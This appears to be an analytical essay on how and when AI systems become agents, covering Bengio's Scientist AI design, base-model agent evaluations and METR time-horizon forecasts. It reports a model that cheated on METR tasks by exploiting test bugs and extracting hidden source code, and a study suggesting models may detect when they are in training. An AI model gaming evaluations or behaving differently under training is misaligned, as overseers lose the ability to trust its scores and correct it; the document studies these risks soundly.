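Gwern had predicted that developers would build agents because people would want outcomes more than advice. The history supports this, especially because people kept trying for years while the agents worked badly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

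Many people tried AutoGPT even though it did not work well, so demand for agents did not depend on good performance. The index measures what agents can do, but not whether customers use them or how they compare with professionals who use AI as a tool. That last comparison is the one that matters for Gwern's claim that agents will replace tools. The number of Muse accounts is also limited as evidence of use, because someone can set up an agent and then only ask it questions.

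At each step in this history, people pushed the systems towards agency by writing the loops, connecting the tools and choosing to reward success on long tasks. This is good evidence that builders and buyers have an incentive to make agents, but it doesn't show that the systems themselves had any incentive to become agents.

### Systems that stayed tools

Whether all AI systems become agents depends partly on the definition of an agent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Scientific American that AI researchers had for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple. By that definition, there is no onset of agency to predict. If an agent has to choose a series of actions and adjust them as results come in, some AI systems clearly do not become agents.

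AlphaFold is a well-known AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to the think tank IFP, its developers trained it on genetic sequences and on protein structures from the Protein Data Bank. The latest version combines several kinds of neural network, but it still predicts structures. Training rewards it for matching known structures, and it can't get better results by changing the proteins, because a protein doesn't change shape in response to a prediction. Similarly, a weather model can't improve its forecasts by changing the weather. Such programs can become parts of an agent, for example if a research agent calls AlphaFold to check an idea, but the agent is then the larger system.

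Ordinary classifiers also remain tools. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities has no goal, because its training does not favour one outcome over another. They count a classifier as having a preference if its developers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. By that standard, a tumour detector that treats a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm has a preference, but it can act on that preference only by labelling scans.

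The program that ranks posts on a social network is a harder case. It looks like a tool because it only produces a list, but developers may score that list by what people do after seeing it. Scientific American recounts how Facebook's algorithms, whose goal in the 2010s was to maximise engagement, learned that inflammatory posts increased it, and how the algorithms promoted hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. AlphaFold and the ranking program both just display results, but only the ranking program gets a better score by influencing people. Controlling how developers score a powerful system may therefore be more important for keeping it from steering events than stopping it from acting directly.

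### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, has made this the basis of a design called Scientist AI. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and restrict the system's actions to giving probabilities. Users could ask it scientific questions or have it check the actions that other AI systems propose.

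Scientist AI's central part, which later papers call the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the research organisation developing the design, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor outputs a probability of 0.05. An ordinary language model instead estimates which words are likely to come next, and those words may be false if many people online repeat a false claim.

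The developers would therefore rewrite the training data. They would record measurements, computed results and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim by a particular source. A web page that says the Earth is flat would become a record that a certain society made this claim in a certain year. The Predictor has to explain why people make such claims, and one possible explanation is that they are true. It treats the claim itself as an unobserved fact and estimates its probability. The developers would also record a character's plea not to be switched off as something to explain rather than an example to copy.

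The Predictor's target is a weighted average over all the theories that might explain the data. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

2^(−L) × P(data given the theory),

where L is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. A theory that is ten bits longer than another and fits the data equally well gets 1,024 times less weight. If two theories have equal weight and only one implies that a new drug is dangerous, the Predictor should say that the risk is about 50 per cent instead of picking one of the theories. Computing the average exactly is impractical, so a neural network would learn to approximate it.

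Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect the Predictor to have no goals. The training data are fixed, so it cannot improve its score by acting on the world. Each question has one correct probability, so it cannot choose an answer for its effects. It keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a continuing plan. A theory of the world that also contained a hidden agenda would take more bits to write down and would probably predict less well, so it would get little weight.

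Training could still produce a learned optimiser by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this with a theorem. They consider harms that would require many coordinated false answers, such as repeatedly calling the steps of a dangerous plan safe. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of error before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share, then

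the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R.

For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous at every level of error (R) and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common (C), the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. The theorem does not supply these numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a random network is very unlikely to make the necessary mistakes in a consistent pattern, and that C should be small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences.

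The argument is weakest on learned planning, for which the previous section gives its strongest evidence. The Sokoban network learned an internal planner because planning helped it score well, even though nobody rewarded it for having one. A very good predictor might also need to plan internally, and C × R would then depend on whether that planning ever affects its safety judgments. The argument gives a reason to think such an effect is unlikely, but nobody has measured C or R in a working system. The paper also sets out requirements for rewriting the data without giving a finished method, and its guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

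LawZero has also published a non-technical overview of the design, as well as a study of language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the disturbed sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect that it is in training. This matters for any design whose safety case depends on the system behaving the same way after training.

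### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can influence events just by publishing a forecast, because people may change what they do when they read it. LawZero compares this to a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail within a month. If the figure is below 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the figure is 50 per cent or more, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 98 per cent. Forecasts of 20 per cent and 98 per cent would therefore both be correct.

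Now suppose the developers wait to see what happens and penalise the predictor by the square of its error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. When the forecast equals the true probability p, the average penalty is

p × (1 − p).

This penalty is 0.16 for the forecast of 20 per cent and about 0.02 for the forecast of 98 per cent. Training on these penalties would favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because an almost certain failure is easier to predict than an uncertain survival. The network would only have to keep giving the kind of answer that had scored well, without representing a desire to ruin anyone.

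Bengio and colleagues reply that their training would never use such a penalty. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of past records, so a forecast of 98 per cent can't earn a better score by causing a panic. The developers may include what happened to the bank in a later Predictor's training data, but only as an ordinary observation. They are also not allowed to choose between versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts proved after publication.

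That still leaves two correct answers to choose from. In this design the Predictor estimates what would happen if a given figure q were published, and separate software, the Scaffold, looks for a figure that satisfies

q = the probability of failure if someone publishes q.

The Scaffold then picks one using rules that people have written and can inspect. A rule that prefers the safer outcome would choose 20 per cent. As another solution, the 2025 paper suggested asking how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever sees the forecast. The answer here would also be 20 per cent, and it would remain correct after publication.

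In some cases, no published forecast can be right. Suppose a forecast of 50 per cent or more prompts the government to rescue the bank, which cuts the risk to 5 per cent, while a lower forecast leaves it at 80 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold could choose the figure that comes closest, but that would be just under 50 per cent, too low to trigger the rescue. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor rule here, and the people who write the Scaffold would have to decide which outcomes they want.

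*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which a network predicts the results of hypothetical reports and a separate search selects the report. The network can then be graded on accuracy alone, as long as training never adjusts it according to which report the search selected.

These replies deal with the incentive that training creates, at least if developers follow the rules, but the rules don't bind customers. A bank regulator that buys forecasts from several companies and keeps the one with the best record would be selecting for accuracy after publication, which is what the developers had agreed not to do. This selection would be much slower and weaker than training, but it could continue for years without anyone noticing.

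### A loop around the predictor

Another objection is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent. A user who wants a delivery by Friday could write a program that drafts three emails to the supplier and uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to work. If the estimates are 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7, the program sends the third email, adds the reply to the Predictor's next input and repeats the process. This is the program Karnofsky described in 2011, with Tallinn's extra lines of code to carry out the plan.

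Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have software carry out the answers. They added that asking for plans could bring back instrumental subgoals even without a reward. In their 2026 paper, they state that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. They propose to put whatever agency people need into the Scaffold and have the Predictor check its actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, while independent checks and other controls would cover the rest of the system.

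The same check applies to answers. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but the system also estimates how likely harm would be with and without the release of this figure. If the risk were 30 per cent with it and 1 per cent without it, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The system would then return "noprediction".

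The loop therefore shows that a system built on a predictor need not remain a tool, though the Predictor itself may still lack goals. This distinction matters in practice because, if Scientist AI works as intended, the goal is in code that people can read and change, as in the hand-written programs Karnofsky had in mind. An automatic check would also take much less time than the human review that Gwern expected competition to eliminate.

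But the system's owner can delete the check as easily as the goal. A company whose agent keeps losing business to faster or less cautious rivals would have a reason to raise the threshold for harm or remove the check. The Predictor would not resist, since it has no preference about how people use its answers.

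## 2025 and 2026: the stages of training at which agentic skills appear

If developers decide whether a system becomes an agent, as the history of language-model agents suggests, agentic skills should appear in a network around the time its developers train for them. Researchers can check this using checkpoints, copies of a network saved at intervals during training. Most checkpoints come from pretraining, when the network can only continue a text, but nearly all tests of agents assume a model that follows instructions. An ordinary scaffold often can't interpret the commands that a pretraining checkpoint writes. Researchers could first train each checkpoint to follow instructions, but they would then be testing a different network.

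In October 2026, Qin, Huang and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a way round this in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They ran base models as agents without changing the models' weights.

### Continuing another agent's log

A base model continues any text it receives, so Qin and colleagues give it the log of a job already under way. Each entry in the log contains some reasoning, a command and the computer's response. The model writes the next reasoning and command, then the scaffold runs the command and adds the response to the log. This repeats until the model submits its work, gets stuck in a loop or reaches 30 steps.

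Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. The model has to find and fix the code responsible, and automatic tests check the repair.

The base models had some help. The first three entries in each log came from a model that had already been through post-training. These entries might show how a project's files were organised or open a relevant one, but the researchers checked that they didn't reveal the repair. They stopped at three entries because some longer openings did reveal it. The scaffold also sent a reminder if a model tried to submit before editing any source file, and a suggestion to try something else if it repeated a command. It sent each message only once.

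On a sample of 100 problems, a borrowed opening raised the score of the base version of Qwen3.5-35B from 24 to 33 per cent and that of MiMo-V2.5 from 28 to 42 per cent. The layout of the log mattered even more. When the researchers wrote it entirely in JSON, a strict data format, Qwen's score fell from 33 to 4 per cent. A network can therefore have a skill and still score low on the test. Comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable, because every model got the same opening for a given problem. A second set of openings changed the scores by no more than three points.

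The borrowed opening also means the test measures only capability. Another model has already accepted the task and begun work, so the results can't show whether a base model would start such a job without being asked.

### Nine checkpoints of one model

The researchers applied the method to nine checkpoints of their own model, which has 30 billion weights. Its pretraining had five stages. The first used general text, and the second used higher-quality text that included questions with answers and examples of following instructions. In the third stage the developers introduced trajectory data, which is text that records an agent's thoughts, actions and results step by step, and they kept using it in the fourth and fifth. They also made the training passages longer, from 8,000 tokens in the first two stages to 32,000, 128,000 and finally 256,000. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

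Each checkpoint attempted all 500 problems eight times. The share of the model's tool calls that were valid rose from 80 per cent at the end of the first stage to 97 per cent at the end of the second. Even then, only 36 per cent of its runs produced a change that could be applied to the code, and 10.15 per cent solved the problem.

The big improvement came in the third stage. Two-thirds of the way through it, the model solved the problem in 22.95 per cent of runs, and by the end in 27.30 per cent. It ran tests more often and got stuck in loops less, and 64 per cent of its runs now produced a usable change. The fourth stage raised the success rate to 29.95 per cent and the fifth to 30.65 per cent. The date of onset therefore depends on the behaviour. The model commonly made valid tool calls before it had seen any trajectory data, but it did not succeed on even a quarter of the repairs until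 afterwards.

The trajectory data may not explain the improvement, because the training passages also became four times as long at that stage. A repair log can easily exceed 8,000 tokens, and the second-stage model needed a mathematical adjustment to read logs longer than any it had trained on. It may have failed partly because it lost track of what it had done. The later stages suggest that length isn't the only cause, since the passages became another eight times as long and the success rate rose by only 3.35 points. But the extra length may have helped little because most repair logs already fit into 32,000 tokens, though not into 8,000, so the study does not separate the two causes.

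The researchers also tracked the model's average score on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding. Someone watching only this average would have had little warning that the model was getting better at repairs. During the last third of the third stage, the average rose by 0.09 points while the success rate on repairs rose by 4.35. In the last third of the first stage, the rises were 0.25 and 2.23 points. The average rose more than the repair rate only in the second stage, by 2.31 points against 0.73, as might be expected, since the developers had chosen that stage's text to improve the average.

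The rise in the first stage is also evidence against the simplest version of the idea that developers put agentic skill into models, because the model improved at repairing software before anyone had trained it on agents' logs. Ordinary pretraining text includes records of commands and their results, which may teach some of the same skills.

### Before and after post-training

Qin and colleagues also compared two publicly available base models with their post-trained versions.

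| Per cent | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34 | 49 | 38 | 74 |
| Ran tests | 86 | 97 | 77 | 100 |
| Edited the code again after a failed test | 32 | 64 | 28 | 57 |
| Explicitly submitted the work | 21 | 52 | 27 | 89 |
| Produced no change to the code | 23 | 13 | 35 | 2 |

The base models already did most of the things a software agent does, but they often gave up after a failed test or never finished. The post-trained versions were much more persistent. Qin and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure the effect of post-training, because the base models had the borrowed openings and the hints, while the post-trained models worked in the ordinary scaffold.

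In a smaller experiment, four base models received the same brief training on 70,000 examples. The two weakest improved most, from about 7 per cent to 19 and 20 per cent. The two strongest gained only about three points each, to 25 and 37 per cent. The ranking stayed the same, which suggests that the test of base models measures something that lasts into post-training, though four models are too few to establish this.

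Base models are also inconsistent. An older Qwen model with 30 billion weights solved 24 per cent of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, but none all eight times. MiMo-V2.5 solved 59 per cent at least once and 16.4 per cent every time. If onset means that a behaviour appears reliably, the older model had not reached it, though someone looking only at its best attempts might have thought it had.

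### Forecasting the finished agent

Pretraining is expensive, so developers would like to know early how good an agent the finished model will be. One method that takes little compute is to measure how well a checkpoint predicts the logs of competent agents. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) used this method to follow a model's progress, since a model that gives high probability to a good agent's next action has learned something about which action to take.

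A year before the checkpoint study, some of the same researchers built *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a set of nearly 6,000 questions made from logs of agents' successful attempts at software and research tasks. For example, a model might be given the first few steps of a repair and have to choose the best next step or write the next command. The researchers used these questions because they thought it infeasible to run base models on whole tasks. The 2026 method later made such runs possible.

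Base models' scores on this exam correlated strongly with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, was a poor guide by comparison. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on it differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. But a correlation across a handful of finished models doesn't show how far off a prediction for a new model is likely to be. The exam's questions also start from logs of successful runs, so a model never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

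The Qwen3 models' average score on the exam's software questions also jumped with size, from 24 per cent with 1.7 billion weights to 39 per cent with 4 billion, then rose to 42 per cent with 8 billion. Qin and colleagues called this emergence at a critical size. That is doubtful, because the jump came from certain kinds of question, and it can't be read as the point at which agency in general begins. Scores for choosing the right plan for setting up a project rose from 35 to 72 per cent between the two smallest sizes. But all the Qwen models scored between 22 and 29 per cent on picking out the faulty code from four passages, about what they would get by guessing.

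Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, made a forecast within a single training run. They were building a model with 2.5 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone, at Meta. Every 50,000 training steps they saved a checkpoint, gave it a fixed course of post-training and measured how well it could use tools. They then fitted a formula that predicts this result from the checkpoint's scores on 20 ordinary benchmarks and one further number, the sampling lift:

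lift = share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries − share solved in a single try.

A checkpoint that solves 30 per cent of problems in one try and 50 per cent within 16 tries has a lift of 20 points. It can find many correct answers that it doesn't usually give, and post-training may make it give them more often. As pretraining went on, the lift shrank and post-training began to add less.

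Zhao and colleagues tested the formula fairly, by fitting it only to checkpoints from before step 500,000 and then applying it to later ones. They found that the forecasts followed the measured scores, but they give no average error. Because the checkpoints were 50,000 steps apart, they had only about nine to fit a formula with 21 inputs. Their method, ridge regression, makes this possible by keeping the weights on the inputs small, but the weights are still uncertain. Coding benchmarks received the most weight, 38 per cent of the total, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an association and not a cause.

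Tool use was also changing slowly enough to make forecasting fairly easy. After the full course of supervised training, the checkpoints from steps 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 scored 39.7, 41.1 and 46.8 per cent respectively on a tool-use test. A forecaster who assumed no change over the last 200,000 steps would have been wrong by less than six points. Without an error figure for the formula, it is hard to tell how much it improves on that. Nor has anyone shown that the formula would work across a change of training data like the one in the third stage of the Tencent model.

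The method with the best-documented error deals with finished models. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, started with 19 inexpensive benchmarks and selected the 100 questions that best predicted scores on a benchmark for agents. In its basic form, the forecast is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀,

where each x is the model's score on one question and each w is a weight fitted to other models. They had 14 models and predicted each one using only the other 13. The average error over four agent benchmarks was 3.80 percentage points, ranging from 2.09 on SWE-bench Verified to 5.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants. When the method had to say which of two models was the better agent, it was right 84 per cent of the time.

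The questions the method selected show why it might fail on a new kind of model. For SWE-bench Verified, 65 of the 100 questions involved images, although the benchmark's software repairs involve only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the leading models most sharply. Answering visual puzzles presumably doesn't make a model better at repairing software, so the connection between the two could disappear if developers changed how they train models. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on future models resembling those used to fit it. They suggest using it to monitor checkpoints during training, but they tested it only on finished models.

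### What developers feed the model

By 2026 many developers were deliberately training models on agents' logs, often during mid-training, a phase between general pretraining and post-training. The reason, according to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), is that ordinary training text does not resemble a working agent's cycle of actions and responses. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses 39.4 billion tokens of agents' logs. Its developers removed about 1 per cent of the logs from an early collection, mostly runs that never finished or that failed in a repeated loop. The developers of *IQuest-Q1* built more than a million software tasks, had an agent attempt them and kept the complete runs. A "base" model may therefore have been trained on many agents' logs before post-training begins, so agentic skill in such a model is poor evidence that agency arises from ordinary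 text.

Training on the logs does seem to improve agentic skills. The model in *SWE-Universe* (2026) rose from about 31 per cent to over 46 per cent on one software benchmark during mid-training on them, though some of that rise could have come from extra training on any text. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) made a closer comparison by giving the same brief fine-tuning to two versions of a small model, one from before agentic mid-training and one from after. The later version scored higher by more than 6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 4 per cent on GAIA.

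The largest test of this kind comes from Alibaba, where Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced agentic continual pretraining. They trained a Qwen base model with 30 billion weights on about 300 billion more tokens of agent data. Much of this data was cheap to make because a language model wrote a plan and a first tool call for each question without running the tool. The researchers also reused old logs, adding alternative actions at each step so that the model would learn to choose among them.

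They then post-trained the original model and the new one identically on each of three sets of examples. The new model scored higher on all four benchmarks each time, by 1.0 to 14.3 points and about six on average. In a separate experiment, they varied the amount of agent data, and the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose from 54.2 per cent with no agent data to 62.2 per cent with 315 billion tokens of it. Nearly half of that gain came from the first 15 billion tokens, and each further point took more data than the last.

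Su and colleagues' original model had no extra pretraining, so the difference they measured may partly reflect the amount of training rather than the agent data. A fairer control would have trained on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text. The original model was also a capable agent after post-training, scoring between 67 and 72 per cent on GAIA, so the early agent data raised agentic skill but was not necessary for it.

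In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao and colleagues post-trained a small model only on long problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and it scored 90.8 per cent on a mathematics test and 0.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. When they trained it only on agents' logs, it scored 30.0 and 25.4 per cent. With both kinds of data, it scored 91.2 and 27.0 per cent. Reasoning ability alone therefore did not produce agentic skill, at least in a model of this size. An unfamiliar format may explain part of the zero score, given how far Qwen's score fell when its log was in JSON. But format can't fully explain poor performance in general, because the second-stage Tencent model made valid tool calls 97 per cent of the time and still failed at nine repairs in ten.

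On this evidence, developers' choice of training text has a large influence on when a model becomes good at agents' work, and most of the steep improvements come after agents' logs are added. It is less clear whether the skill would fail to develop without them. Developers could test this by training two copies of the second-stage checkpoint on passages of 32,000 tokens, one with agents' logs and the other with long ordinary documents such as books and whole programs. If the second copy remained near 10 per cent, the logs would be responsible for the jump. If it also rose to 27 per cent, developers could not count on delaying agentic skill by leaving the logs out. For now, developers who want to detect the onset would have to test agentic skill directly from the first stage, because the Tencent model was already improving at agents' work then, while its ordinary scores hardly moved.

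## 2022 to 2026: forecasting agentic skills from one model generation to the next

A developer can test checkpoints during a training run, but anyone planning years ahead needs to know what models that don't yet exist will be able to do. In 2022 there was some reason to think nobody could predict this. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of skills that small language models lacked and much larger ones had, with little sign of improvement in between. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

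In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that much of the suddenness came from how researchers marked the tests. As Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) summarise the finding, a jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and successive models get each digit right 50, 80 and 95 per cent of the time. Giving credit for each digit shows steady progress, but counting only fully correct answers gives scores of 3, 33 and 77 per cent.

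### Fifty steps in a row

The same arithmetic has a larger effect on agents, because their tasks take many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing n steps is

p^n.

An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task in about 0.5 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds in 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent in 95 per cent. Someone who tested only whole tasks would see an agent that almost always failed, followed a generation or two later by one that usually succeeded.

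This kind of onset is real even if Schaeffer's argument is right, because all-or-nothing marking is often the correct way to judge an agent. A customer who orders a working website has no use for 45 correct steps out of 50. The argument does suggest a possible method of forecasting. If errors per step have been falling steadily, a researcher can extend that trend and calculate when agents will start to complete tasks of a given length. An agent that gets 90 per cent of steps right has even odds of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99 per cent the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent to 693. Each tenfold cut in errors therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same odds.

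Real agents can also notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, its effective success per step becomes

p + (1 − p) × r.

An agent that gets 90 per cent of steps right at the first attempt and repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that is right 99 per cent of the time. Repairing errors raises its success rate on the 50-step task from 0.5 to 61 per cent, a gain that a forecaster who tracked only first attempts would miss. In Qin and colleagues' study, the post-trained models were about twice as likely as the base models to edit their code again after a failed test, so post-training may well raise success rates in this way. But repair takes extra steps, and it works only if the agent can detect the mistake, which can take seconds for a bug that fails a test and a year for a badly chosen research project.

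### Hours of human work

Counting steps is awkward because one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures tasks by how long they take people, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of completing.

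METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation gets this number. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

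ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

The left side is the log odds of success. It falls by β each time the task doubles in length, and α is higher for more capable agents. The odds are even when the right side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, an agent with α = 6 and β = 1 has a horizon of 64 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 73 per cent on a 32-minute task and 27 per cent on a 128-minute task.

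A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, measured by how long it takes people, and not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times are also new to each project, and someone who already knew the code might need much less than two hours. The figure doesn't carry over to other kinds of work either. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and its agents did much worse when people judged the overall quality of their work than when an automatic check scored it.

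Like the test of base models, the time horizon measures capability and not propensity.

### What faster doubling does to a forecast

METR's first results showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024.

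The choice between these figures matters more the further ahead one looks. The best model in the revision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The projections below extend each trend from that starting point, with 167 hours as a month of full-time work.

| Trend measured | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Time to reach a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 32 months |
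| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 15 months |

About half of this apparent acceleration, from a doubling time of 196 days to one of 131, comes from the new tasks and the slightly different set of models. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the new task set is better overall, but concedes that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

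On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR used these trends to predict that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and she added a little in case the recent pace continued. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the longest horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

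*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which METR published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks to METR's measurements. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week, about 40 hours, is at the top of Cotra's January range, well short of her March guess, and close to the 37 hours that the trend since 2023 implied for a year after Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the working-week figure is rounded and second-hand, and the new set contains different tasks. Still, a simple extrapolation over one year seems to have done better than either of Cotra's adjustments to it.

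Over shorter periods, the measurements are too imprecise to test a trend well. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, "on-trend" at 162 minutes, but the range was 75 to 350 minutes. At the pace since 2023, models take more than nine months to progress from the bottom of that range to the top.

### Above sixteen hours

As the agents improved, METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to test them. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach this range. In the January revision, METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take.

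In June OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results depended almost entirely on how METR marked the runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. (Whether cheating is a sign of aims nobody gave the model is a separate matter.)

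METR (2026) worked out the horizon in three ways:

- Counting the cheating runs as failures, its usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data at all.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at the pace since 2023. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may have been sensible, but figures that have to be interpreted using the trend can't also be used to test it.

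Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them all by 2.3. At the pace of growth since 2023, an error of that size would shift the date of any given horizon by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

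Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the log₂(t) in METR's formula with a flexible curve and fitted it to results from 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. They also found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match a general measure of ability once both are on the same scale, so METR's chart may be a good record of overall progress even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

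Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch above 30 hours, where METR's old tasks end, but Cotra gives a reason to expect one. Several people can hardly share the debugging of one failed test, but a month-long project splits fairly easily into pieces, and projects lasting years nearly always consist of smaller ones. If large projects could always be split this way, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But if she is even partly right, agents could become able to run very large projects soon after they can do two weeks' work, and much sooner than a straight line on METR's chart would suggest.

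### A forecast made in February 2025

The forecast by Pimpale and colleagues is easier to score because it gave percentages on a public benchmark for a particular date. They predicted that in January 2026, agents with a simple scaffold would score 54 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software repairs, and the best agents would score 87 per cent.

Their method has two stages. The first uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The ratings of the best models had risen in nearly a straight line over time, so Pimpale and colleagues extended it:

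rating = a × date + b.

An S-shaped curve then converts the rating to a benchmark score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c × rating + d))).

They fitted the line to the leading models and the curve to all models with scores. The curve allows for slow progress near 0 and 100 per cent and a rapid rise in between.

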